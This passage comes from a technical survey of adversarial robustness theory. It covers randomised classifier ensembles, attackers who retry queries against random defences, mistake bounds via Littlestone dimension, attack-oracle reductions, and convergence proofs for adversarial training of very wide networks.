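| (1,1) | 1 | −3 | 0 | (0,1) |
| (−1,−1) | −1 | 3 | 0 | (−2,−1) |
| (2,1) | 1 | −5 | 0 | (0,1) |

The solver reaches a score of at least 1 in every round, so the procedure declares success and returns the average of its answers. If the solver answered (−2,−1) in a fraction $p$ of the rounds, this average is

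$$\bar x=(1-p)\,(0,1)+p\,(-2,-1)=(-2p,\;1-2p).$$

It scores $4p-1$ against (−1,−1) and $1-6p$ against (2,1). Both scores are −1/5 at $p=1/5$, and for any other $p$ one of them is lower than that. The procedure is supposed to guarantee a score of nearly 1 against every attack, but however long it runs, its solution guarantees at most −1/5, which is worse than the 0 that (0,0) guarantees.

The attacker's regret explains the failure. Its total score over $T$ rounds is at least $T$, but some fixed attack, used in every round, would have scored $-T/5$ or less against the same decisions. Its regret is therefore at least $1.2\,T$, although follow the perturbed leader has regret of order $\sqrt T$ against non-anticipatory adversaries.

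This refutes Theorem 2 in the 2015 journal version of Ben-Tal and colleagues' paper (Theorem 4 in the 2014 preprint). They noticed that the solver's answers depend on the attacker's random draws, but their proof accounts only for the earlier draws and averages over the current one as if the solver's answer were already fixed. Their guarantee for robust quadratic programs relied on this theorem.

Their gradient method is unaffected. A gradient attacker can reach points between the corners, such as (0,0), the midpoint of (1,1) and (−1,−1). Every decision scores 0 there, so the solver correctly reports that the problem has no solution. Chen and colleagues' method is also sound, because its model player trains on the whole weighted mixture of loss functions, not on one drawn from it. Follow the perturbed leader works if the other player is also an online learner, as in Pokutta and Xu's Theorem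 4.4.

### Classifiers that randomise when deployed

A defender can also randomise after training, by keeping several classifiers and drawing one for each input. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue for this in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* by showing that deterministic play may have no equilibrium. They consider two classes and an attacker who can move every input a limited distance. If the attacker faces no penalty for moving inputs, an equilibrium can exist, but it may be a trivial one in which the attacker pushes every input towards the decision boundary and the defender has no better boundary to switch to.

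Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker slightly, either for each input moved or for the distance moved, and prove that no deterministic equilibrium exists. With a penalty per input, the attacker moves only the inputs that it can push across the boundary. This removes one class from a strip beside the boundary, so the defender does better by relabelling the strip. The old attack is then no longer optimal. They also prove that a defender can always improve on a deterministic classifier by occasionally replacing it with the best response to the optimal attack against it.

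Their experiment is less convincing than the theorems. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of two networks reached 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. The mixture used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, the other 20%. If the first network was about as robust as the one that scored 42%, an attacker who ignored the second network would have reduced the mixture's accuracy to at most $0.8\times42\%+0.2\times100\%=53.6\%$. The reported 55% is higher, so the adapted attack was probably weaker than attacking the first network alone.

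Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that adapted PGD overestimates the robustness of randomised ensembles. Under a stronger attack, the ensembles they tested were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained model. A later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), works out when such ensembles can still help and proposes a way to train them.

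*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removes the penalty for attacking and lets both sides randomise. In its example, half the data are negative and lie at 0, while the positive half is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels points positive only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each alone is wrong on every attacked input. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still move all the positive points to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But it can fool only one classifier on each negative point, because it must move the point either left or right. The error rate therefore falls from 1 to 3/4.

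The attacker has to randomise too, because if it always moved the negative points to the right, the defender could switch to the first classifier and cut the error rate to 1/2. When both toss fair coins, neither gains by changing strategy. Meunier and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria of this kind exist, to any desired accuracy, for every bounded loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition.

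They also give an algorithm for finding the best mixture of $L$ fixed classifiers. It adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent while the attacker responds to the current probabilities. The learner is strong because it chooses probabilities deterministically and draws a classifier only at deployment. If losses are at most $M$ and the attack is accurate to within $\delta$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within $2\delta+2M\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum. With four classifiers, 10,000 rounds and losses of at most 1, this bound is $0.04+2\delta$. But finding the best attack is usually NP-hard, so $\delta$ may be large.

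For CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues used PGD and trained the networks along with the probabilities. Mixtures of two to four networks beat standard adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, but took about four to twelve times as much computation to train. Each result is the better of two runs, and Meunier and colleagues say it is difficult to draw precise conclusions.

### When mixing helps

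A mixture helps when the attacker can fool each classifier separately but not all of them with the same perturbation. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, measure this with the *matching penny gap*. For a given input, this is the probability of drawing a classifier that some perturbation fools, minus the highest probability of drawing one that any single perturbation fools. They prove that

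$$\text{error of the mixture}=\text{average error of its members}-\text{average gap},$$

where all errors are error rates under attack. In Meunier and colleagues' example, the gap is 1/2 for the negative points and zero for the others. The average gap is 1/4, which accounts for the fall from 1 to 3/4. To beat the best single classifier, the average gap must exceed the difference between the members' average error and the error of that best classifier.

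With only two classes, however, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also show that some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. This classifier takes a weighted vote of the mixture's members and compares the result with a suitable threshold. In the example, a classifier that always answers "positive" has an error rate of 1/2 under attack, compared with 3/4 for the mixture. The mixture looked good only because the example allowed just two classifiers. This doesn't contradict the theorems of Pinot and colleagues, which assume that attacks carry a penalty.

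Randomisation may matter more when there are more than two classes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study this case in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* and conclude that randomisation can be crucial to robustness.

### If the attacker sees the draw or can try again

All these guarantees let the attacker know the classifiers and their probabilities, but require it to choose a perturbation before the draw. If $\mu$ is the distribution over classifiers and $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, revealing the draw changes the error rate from

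$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The second expression is the members' average error, so the defender loses exactly the average matching penny gap. In the example, the error rate returns to 1.

An attacker who cannot see the draw may still wait for a favourable one. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who resubmits the same input until the classifier gets it wrong. If each query triggers a fresh draw and the classifier is right with probability $p$, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p=0.9$, this is 35% after ten attempts and 12% after twenty. The guarantee for a mixture limits the error rate per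 attempt, so it offers little protection if the attacker needs only one success.

Reusing the same random numbers for every query prevents this, because resubmitting an input then gives the same answer. Lucas and colleagues tested such deterministic versions of three randomised defences. One was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. With five or more copies, its random and deterministic versions were about equally robust under PGD. The two versions of a defence that cleans up inputs with an energy-based model also did equally well.

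The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an input and removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh random noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. A cycle of three patterns is predictable, so part of the 88% may be due to the attack not accounting for changes in the noise.

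*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to remove the randomness more systematically by making several random draws in advance, keeping them fixed and taking a majority vote. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options the attacker has. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) compared deterministic and randomised versions of a defence against attackers who repeatedly query a model for its confidence scores. The two versions performed almost identically under every attack tactic tried.

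Secrecy is more useful against an attacker who can neither see nor query the model and must prepare the attack on a substitute. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tests nine such attacks across 181 image classifiers. The attacks worked best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. For undefended CIFAR-10 targets, an undefended substitute lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points more, on average, than a defended one. For defended targets, a defended substitute lowered accuracy by only about 5 points more than an undefended one, so a defender who has already trained a robust model gains much less from hiding that fact.

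## How many successful attacks must a learner suffer before it is robust?

A regret bound allows attacks to keep succeeding indefinitely, as long as no fixed model would have done better. A stronger bound, called a *mistake bound*, is possible if some model in the class withstands every permitted attack. It limits the total number of errors a learner makes on any sequence of examples, however long, that some model in its class labels correctly. The simplest learners with such bounds are deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by predicting their choices.

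### Halving and the Littlestone dimension

Suppose there are 1,024 candidate models, each of which answers yes or no to every input, and one of them is always right. The *halving algorithm* answers each input by majority vote among the remaining candidates. If the answer is wrong, it discards every candidate that voted for it, which is at least half of those left. After ten mistakes at most $1{,}024/2^{10}=1$ candidate remains. This must be the one that is always right, since it is never discarded, so an eleventh mistake is impossible. With $N$ candidates, the algorithm makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes.

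Some classes require far fewer mistakes than this. If each candidate labels one input of its own yes and all the others no, the majority vote is no, and the first mistake identifies the right candidate. Other classes require all ten. Suppose the inputs are the positions 1 to 1,023 on a line, and each candidate labels positions above a certain cut yes and those below it no. The opponent asks about the middle of the range where the cut could still lie, declares the learner's answer wrong, and continues with the half that remains. It can do this ten times, and some cut is always consistent with its answers.

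This strategy generalises to a tree in which each node is an input and its two branches are the labels yes and no. The opponent walks down the tree and always takes the branch that the learner did not predict. This works if, for every path from top to bottom, some model in the class gives exactly the labels on that path. The *Littlestone dimension* is the depth of the deepest such tree, so the opponent can force every deterministic learner to make at least that many mistakes.

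Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, also gave a learner that never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of its initial set of candidates. It resembles halving, but compares the two groups of candidates by their Littlestone dimension instead of their size, and gives the answer of the group with the higher dimension. Suppose the current candidates have dimension $d$. The two groups can't both have dimension $d$, because joining their trees under the current input would make a working tree of depth $d+1$. A mistake therefore leaves candidates of dimension at most $d-1$, so the learner can make at most $d$ mistakes from this point. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which uses this theory to study how to check chains of reasoning, notes that later work extended the result to more than two labels.

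Learning from random examples depends on a different quantity, the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cuts on a line have VC dimension 1, since no cut can label the left of two points yes and the right one no. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite if the cut can be any real number, as *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) points out, because the opponent can keep halving the interval forever. A few hundred random examples would locate the cut well enough for most purposes.

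### From few mistakes to a low robust loss

A limit on mistakes can be turned into a guarantee for new data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, do this with an *attack oracle*, an idealised attack that takes a model and a labelled example. It either returns a permitted perturbation that the model gets wrong or certifies that none exists. The method also needs an online learner with mistake bound $M$ that changes its model only after a mistake. Finally, it assumes that some model in the class has a robust loss of zero, where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Training then goes as follows:

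1. Draw a new labelled example and send it to the oracle with the current model.
2. If the oracle returns a perturbation, pass this to the online learner with the correct label, and switch to the learner's updated model.
3. Stop when one model has survived $k$ new examples in a row.

The perfectly robust model labels all of these perturbations correctly, because each is a permitted change to an input it classifies robustly. The mistake bound therefore applies to the sequence of successful attacks, so the run produces at most $M+1$ different models.

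Suppose one of these models has a robust loss above $\varepsilon$. It survives each new example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it survives $k$ in a row with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k\le e^{-\varepsilon k}$. The run gives up to $M+1$ models a chance to be lucky, so the probability of stopping with a bad one is at most

$$(M+1)\,e^{-\varepsilon k},\qquad\text{which equals }\delta\text{ if }k=\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{M+1}{\delta}.$$

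Each successful attack ends a streak of at most $k$ examples, and the last streak has length $k$. The run therefore uses at most $(M+1)k$ examples and the same number of oracle calls. Montasser and colleagues state the bound as

$$\frac{2M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

For the 1,024 candidates, $M=10$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $2{,}000\times\ln 200$, or about 10,600 examples. The direct count gives $k=540$ and a lower total of 5,940. Either way, we can be 95% confident that at most one new input in a hundred has a permitted perturbation that fools the final model.

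Unlike the regret bounds, this guarantee covers the last iterate, does not require convexity, and applies directly to new data. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about twice as many examples, rather than four times as many. These advantages depend on the assumption that a perfectly robust model exists.

Montasser and colleagues give the example of a class of OR functions. Such a function works like a filter that flags a message if it contains any word from a secret list drawn from $n$ possible words. A simple learner starts with all $n$ words on its list. It can only err by flagging a harmless message, and when it does, it removes every word in that message from the list. Each mistake removes at least one word, so the learner makes at most $n$ mistakes. For 100 words, the bound is about 152,000 examples at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The class has $2^{100}$ members, so halving has the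 same mistake bound, but taking a vote over that many members is infeasible in practice.

### Why an ordinary learner is not enough

This bound does not depend on the number of possible perturbations, which is a benefit of using an online learner. An ordinary learner guarantees only that its model will do well on new examples like those it was trained on. Montasser and colleagues prove that a method with only an ordinary learner and an attack oracle may need as many oracle calls as there are perturbations.

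The construction has two training inputs with opposite labels and $2k$ further points. A random half of these points are perturbations of the first input, and the rest are perturbations of the second. The training method isn't given this split, and each oracle call reveals the correct label of at most one point. The ordinary learner fits any data it receives but changes its model as little as possible, so its output reveals almost nothing about the remaining points. In the worst case, the method needs at least $k$ calls. The difficulty comes from this learner, since the class to be learned contains only one model and an online learner for that class would make no mistakes.

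A count of successful attacks that grows with the number of possible perturbations is impractically large for images. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets each of an image's 3,072 pixel values change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction. Each value then has up to 17 options, so the number of possible perturbations of a single image can have 3,780 digits.

An ordinary learner does better if the training method knows the perturbation set. In that case, Montasser and colleagues treat every perturbation of every training input as a separate example and apply boosting. Boosting calls the learner repeatedly, puts more weight on the examples it gets wrong, and combines the resulting models by a vote. The number of calls grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of perturbations. For the CIFAR-10 set, that logarithm is about 12,600 in base 2. They also prove that some problems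 require a number of calls proportional to the logarithm. Images have too many perturbations to list, so the method would need a subroutine that samples them with the right weights.

### Which classes can an attack oracle make robust?

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that does not know the perturbation set and sees only the attacks that an oracle returns. They prove that a perfect attack oracle makes robust learning possible exactly when the hypothesis class is online learnable, meaning that its Littlestone dimension $d$ is finite.

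Their simplest method looks more like ordinary training, because it reuses its data. It goes through the training set again and again, passing each successful attack to the online learner, until a full pass produces no success. Every earlier pass contains at least one mistake, so there are at most $d+1$ passes. The final model depends only on the examples that caused a mistake, of which there are at most $d$, and training on those alone would give the same model. The rest of the training set therefore works much like an independent test. The number of examples required is

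$$2d+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(d\ln4+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

With $d=10$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, this is about 3,400 examples. The oracle may have to answer about 37,000 calls, since it checks the whole set up to eleven times.

The two papers contain several such trade-offs between data and attacks. The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Method | Robust loss on new data | Examples | Oracle calls |
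|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after a long streak | $\varepsilon$ | $d\ln(d/\delta)/\varepsilon$ | Same as examples |
| Cycle through the training set | $\varepsilon$ | $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ | $d$ times the examples |
| Vote among many cycled models | $\varepsilon$ | Depends on VC dimensions, not on $d$ | $d$ times an exponential in the VC dimensions |
| Weighted vote, no perfect model needed | Twice the best possible, plus $\varepsilon$ | $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ | Square of the examples |
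| Try every subset, no perfect model needed | Best possible, plus $\varepsilon$ | Depends on VC dimensions, not on $d$ | Exponential in the examples |

The last two rows apply to most real problems, where no model is perfectly robust, and their guarantees are much weaker. If the best model in the class has a robust loss of 30%, the weighted vote is guaranteed only a robust loss of at most a little over 60%. A model that gives the same answer to every input does better than that guarantee when there are two equally common classes, with a robust loss of 50%. The method in the last row achieves the better guarantee of the two by searching for the largest part of the training set on which perfect robustness is possible. With 3,400 examples, it may have to search up to $2^{3400}$ subsets.

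For the lower bound, Montasser and colleagues return to cuts on a line. The data consist of two inputs, the leftmost point with one label and the rightmost with the other. An attacker can move the left input anywhere up to a hidden cut, and the right input anywhere beyond it. A robust model has to place its boundary exactly at that cut, and the learner can find it only by asking the oracle. Even with enough clean data to know the distribution perfectly, the learner can still need a number of calls proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible cuts, which is the Littlestone dimension of the class.

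For other classes the lower bound is much weaker. A class with Littlestone dimension $d$ must contain about $\log_2 d$ cuts of this kind, and the proof then takes the logarithm of that number. If $d$ is a million, the proof shows only that about two oracle calls are necessary, while the upper bounds grow with $d$ itself. An infinite dimension still rules out robust learning, because the class then contains arbitrarily many cuts. It is not known whether every class with a large finite dimension needs many attacks.

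### Imperfect attacks and live attackers

A perfect oracle is usually unavailable, and PGD can find successful attacks but can't provide certificates. Montasser and colleagues therefore also consider an attacker that may miss perturbations and may act at random, but doesn't learn or change over time. The streak method works as before, with a failed attack in place of the oracle's certificate, and needs about as many examples. The proof is also the same, but a long streak now shows only that this particular attacker rarely succeeds, and a better one might still fool the final model on every input.

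The guarantee is broader if the learner keeps learning after deployment. A real attacker knows the current model and perturbs a stream of incoming inputs, and after each attempt the learner finds out the correct label and can update. The total number of successful attacks is at most the learner's mistake bound, because each one is a mistake on a sequence that the perfectly robust model labels correctly. Littlestone's learner lowers this bound to $d$. The bound holds even if the attacker improves or a different attacker takes over, and the learner needs no description of the perturbation set.

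This limit on the total doesn't determine when the mistakes will occur. A learner with $M=10$ that has suffered nine successful attacks might go a year without another and then suffer the tenth, and its record wouldn't show beforehand whether one was still to come. The streak method can stop with confidence only because its examples are random draws from a fixed distribution and its attacker stays the same. The live version also needs someone to notice each successful attack and supply the right label, and it counts every success equally, however much harm it does.

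### A dimension that takes account of the perturbation set

The Littlestone dimension depends only on the class of models. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) works out the exact number of mistakes when the learner also knows what the attacker is allowed to do. In each round, the attacker shows a perturbed input, the learner predicts a label, and the attacker then reveals the original input and its correct label. The attacker also chooses the original inputs and their labels, but some model in the class must be robustly correct on all of them.

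The new dimension again comes from a tree. Each node now holds two original inputs, $x^0$ and $x^1$, that share at least one perturbation. The attacker shows the learner a shared perturbation. If the learner predicts 1, the attacker reveals $x^0$ with label 0, and if the learner predicts 0, it reveals $x^1$ with label 1. The tree is valid if, for every path, some model in the class robustly and correctly labels all the originals revealed along it. The dimension $L$ is the depth of the deepest valid tree, and Ashkezari proves that the best possible mistake bound is exactly $L$. If the attacker can't change inputs, $x^0$ and $x^1$ are the same and $L$ is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

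To reach this bound, the learner lists as candidates every original that could have produced the input it sees, paired with each label that is still possible. It compares each candidate labelled 0 with each candidate labelled 1, using a version of Littlestone's algorithm to pick a winner. If some candidate wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts that candidate's label, and otherwise it gives a default answer. Whenever the learner is wrong, the true original must have lost at least one comparison. Each mistake therefore corresponds to an error by the comparison algorithm, which makes at most $L$ errors.

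$L$ is never larger than the ordinary Littlestone dimension, because the shared perturbations in a valid tree form an ordinary Littlestone tree. It can be far smaller. For example, if the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey image, a robustly correct model must give all the originals the same label, and the learner makes at most one mistake before it knows which. The bound is this small because it assumes that a robustly correct model exists, which is true for hardly any data here, so a low $L$ does not show that useful robust models exist.

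Knowing the perturbation set doesn't help the learner with cuts on the real line. If the attacker can move a number by up to $r$, it can show any point $p$ and later claim that the original was $p-r$ or $p+r$. So it can halve the interval forever, as before, which makes $L$ infinite.

Ashkezari also covers two cases with weaker assumptions. If no model is perfectly robust, the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds is between the order of $\sqrt{LT}$ and $\sqrt{LT\log T}$. If the true perturbation set is unknown but is on a finite list of $G$ possibilities, the learner can run one copy of the algorithm for each and follow the majority. It drops copies that err and starts again with the full list when none are left. The learner then makes about $(L+1)\log_2 G$ mistakes, where $L$ is the dimension for the true set. With $L=10$ and 1,024 possible sets, that is roughly 110 mistakes instead of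 10. Open questions include what happens with an infinite list and whether the learner can manage without seeing the original inputs.

### What the numbers mean for real models

In exact arithmetic, a neural network that can compare one pixel with a threshold has an infinite Littlestone dimension, so these bounds do not apply to it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the dimension finite. For example, a learner can learn a threshold on a single 16-bit input with at most 16 mistakes, because the input has at most 65,536 possible values.

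A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has $7\times10^9\times16=112$ billion bits in total. If it answers yes-or-no questions, there are at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ different models, so halving makes at most 112 billion mistakes. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, cycling through the training set would need about 31 trillion labelled examples, and the formula for the streak method gives about 640 trillion. At the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are enough for the cycling method only if the mistake bound is about 177 or less.

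The figure of 112 billion may be much too high. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and even a vast class can have a low Littlestone dimension. One example is the class of candidates that each output "yes" for only one input. But we can't work out how much lower the true figure is from the number of weights alone.

A mistake bound depends on the algorithm as well as the class, so even a low dimension would not by itself determine how many successful attacks a learner suffers. The halving algorithm would have to evaluate up to $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ models on every input. After a small step of gradient descent, the new model may still get the same perturbed input wrong, and it may also get wrong one that it had previously learned.

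Even for simple classes, some algorithms can make far more mistakes than others. Suppose only $k$ of the $n$ words matter to the message filter. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm multiplies weights up or down after a mistake and makes a number of mistakes proportional to $k\log n$. The older perceptron instead adds or subtracts the misclassified input, which amounts to gradient descent on a linear classifier. An opponent can force it to make at least $n-k+1$ mistakes. With 10,000 words of which 5 matter, that is 9,996 mistakes, although the class can be learned with far fewer.

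In practice, neural networks show little sign of eventually ceasing to make mistakes. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Pethick and colleagues, the error rate was almost one half. That rate is consistent with a mistake bound in the billions, since such a run would make far fewer mistakes than that. It is equally consistent with no network of that kind being perfectly robust, in which case no mistake bound would apply however long the training lasted.

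## Do the bounds apply to neural networks?

The regret bound for online gradient descent assumes a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) extends the proof to extremely wide networks, whose loss is almost convex as long as training doesn't move the weights far. The theorem covers deep networks and any attack, but it requires networks far too wide to build.

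### Why very wide networks are nearly convex

The networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given image, changing the weights of one layer changes the network's output linearly until some unit switches on or off. In a very wide network, many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output, much as many tiny changes to pixels do in an adversarial example. Each weight therefore needs to change very little, and few units switch.

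Near its random starting point, the network's output for a given image is thus almost a linear function of the weights. It is still a complicated function of the image, so the network can draw curved boundaries between classes. The usual losses are convex in the output, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. Gao and colleagues prove that for any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of the weights near the starting point,

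$$f_t(\theta')\;\ge\; f_t(\theta)+\nabla f_t(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)-\xi.$$

If $\xi$ were zero, this would be ordinary convexity. The error $\xi$ is of order $m^{-1/6}R^{4/3}H^{5/2}\sqrt{\log m}$, where $m$ is the number of units in each layer, $H$ is the number of hidden layers and $R$ measures how far the weights may move. The error approaches zero as the network gets wider, but slowly, since halving it takes about 64 times the width.

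Similar results existed for ordinary training, but they only had to hold at the training images. An attacker can pick any image in the perturbation set, so Gao and colleagues extend the result to all inputs at once. They show that a small change in the input has the same effect on later layers as a small change in the weights of the first trained layer.

### The attack as an arbitrary opponent

A separate problem is that a slight change in the weights can make PGD return a completely different perturbation, so the surrogate loss may jump. The usual convergence proofs for wide networks therefore do not apply. The online analysis avoids this because the perturbed inputs are fixed within each round. The function $f_t$ then varies smoothly enough with the weights for the proof to work, regardless of how the attack produced those inputs.

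The rest follows the convex proof, except that each round can add up to $\xi$ to the regret. With step size $\eta$, the average regret is then at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}+\xi.$$

More rounds and smaller steps shrink the first two terms but don't change $\xi$. For a network of fixed width, the proof therefore shows only that the average regret eventually falls to about $\xi$, not that adversarial training is a no-regret learner.

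### The theorem and its price

Theorem 4.1 concerns a network with $H$ hidden layers of $m$ ReLU units each, whose input and output layers keep their random initial values. All inputs, perturbed or not, have length 1, and the perturbation sets of images with different labels don't overlap. The loss is smooth and convex in the network's output and has a bounded slope. Let $B(R)$ be the set of weights for which every hidden layer lies within $R/\sqrt m$ of its initial value, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes. Each training step attacks the whole training set, takes a gradient step, and moves the weights back to the nearest point of $B(R)$ if they have left it.

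Suppose that $R$ is at least some constant and that the width $m$ is at least of order

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\varepsilon^7},\; d^2\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. With step size $\eta$ at most of order $\varepsilon/(mH^2)$, and a number of steps $T$ of order $R^2/(m\varepsilon\eta)$, training achieves with high probability

$$\min_{t\le T} f_t(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta\in B(R)}\rho(\theta)+\varepsilon.$$

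The surrogate loss of the best iterate on the training set comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust loss near the starting point.

The number of steps is reasonable. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten layers and $R=1$, the largest permitted step size makes it about 10,000, before constants. The width, however, is of order $10^{16}\times10^7=10^{23}$, so each hidden layer would have about $10^{46}$ weights. The requirement is also extremely sensitive to its inputs:

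| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Hidden layers | Radius $R$ | Width, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | $7\times10^{11}$ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | $10^{23}$ |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1 | $10^{25}$ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | $5\times10^{25}$ |

In the case with width $10^{23}$, the theorem lets a layer's weights move, on average, by less than one part in $10^{23}$. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic resolves about one part in $10^{16}$, so a computer would round most of these changes away. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that extra depth can only worsen their bound, and they conjecture that training doesn't need the projection onto $B(R)$ in practice.

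### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem bounds the surrogate loss, so it guarantees nothing against attacks stronger than the one used in training. For example, it still applies when the training attack leaves every image unchanged. This is ordinary training, and the theorem then guarantees only a low loss on clean images. To bound the robust loss, we have to add the attack gap, as in the convex case, but the theorem does not bound this gap.

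Choosing the best iterate can widen the gap, because picking the lowest surrogate loss favours iterates that the attack happened to do badly against as well as iterates that are robust. The proof also bounds the average surrogate loss over the run, which avoids this selection effect. Neither bound applies to the last iterate, which can cycle forever even in a linear game.

The bound also does not guarantee robustness on new data, since a network could fit every attacked training image and still fail on most attacked test images. And it compares the network only with others in $B(R)$, which may contain no robust network.

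### From exponential to polynomial width

For two-layer networks, Gao and colleagues prove that $B(R)$ contains a robust network if $R$ is large enough. In the case they work out in full, which uses a squared version of ReLU, the width grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon^{d+1}$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about $10^{785}$. The exponential comes from the proof that a robust network exists, which relies on approximating general functions of $d$ variables. Their convergence theorem for two-layer networks with smooth units needs no projection and a width of order only $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100 for $R=1$ and the same $\varepsilon$.

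Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replace this step with a more efficient construction. They study two-layer ReLU networks and assume that any two training inputs are at least $\delta$ apart, while the attacker can move each by at most $r<\delta/2$. With $\gamma=\delta(\delta-2r)$ and $n$ training examples, a width and number of steps polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ are enough to reach a surrogate loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on the training set, again for the best iterate. Training needs no projection because the weights provably stay near their starting point.

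The robust network in this proof is a kind of lookup table. For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it contains a term $y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x)$, where $q$ is a polynomial that is close to 1 if $x$ is near $x_i$ and close to 0 if $x$ is near any other training image. Their sum gives the right answer throughout the perturbation set of every training image. If the images are well separated, $q$ can have a low degree, and a moderately wide ReLU network can approximate it without moving far from its random initial weights.

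This works for any labels, including random ones. The theorem would therefore hold even for training data that carry no information about new images, so it can't explain why adversarially trained networks withstand some attacks on images outside the training set.

The improvement also depends on $\gamma$ not being small. With 50,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $n/\varepsilon$ is 500,000. Zhang and colleagues note that random inputs in many dimensions are about 1.22 apart and that $r$ is usually at most 0.05. This gives $\gamma\approx1.4$, and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ is about 14,000. If the closest pair were 0.5 apart, $\gamma$ would be 0.2 and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ would be $3\times10^{28}$. The condition applies even to pairs with the same label, so one near-duplicate can make the bound useless. Zhang and colleagues found that few images in a sample of 500 from CIFAR-10 had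 a very close neighbour, and they suggest removing such images and counting them as errors.

Robust fitting seems to require some extra capacity. Gao and colleagues prove that a class able to robustly fit every labelling of any $n$ well-separated $d$-dimensional inputs must have a VC dimension of at least about $nd/2$. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this is 77 million. Fitting the same images without perturbations requires a VC dimension of order $n\log n$, or roughly half a million. This difference is consistent with the failure of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. But the bound is for classes that can fit every labelling, and a much smaller class may be enough to fit the real labels.

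### Guarantees on new data for simpler models

Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) point out in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* that both of these papers bound only the training loss. Zou et al. instead bound the robust error on new data for linear classifiers, for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula. They allow some labels to be wrong, so a perfectly robust classifier need not exist.

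Let OPT be the robust error rate of the best linear classifier. If the attacker can move inputs a limited straight-line distance and the data are, for instance, Gaussian, adversarial training with a convex loss reaches a robust error rate of order $\sqrt{\text{OPT}}$, up to logarithmic factors. When OPT is 1%, this is about 10% before constants. The rate improves to order OPT with a sigmoidal loss, which is not convex and levels off for badly misclassified examples. Convexity makes the optimisation easier to analyse, but a convex loss can be a poor measure of the number of errors. The bounds are also weaker when the attacker is limited in how much it can change each pixel, as is common with images. With 3,072 input values per image and an OPT of 1%, the bound for convex losses exceeds 100%.

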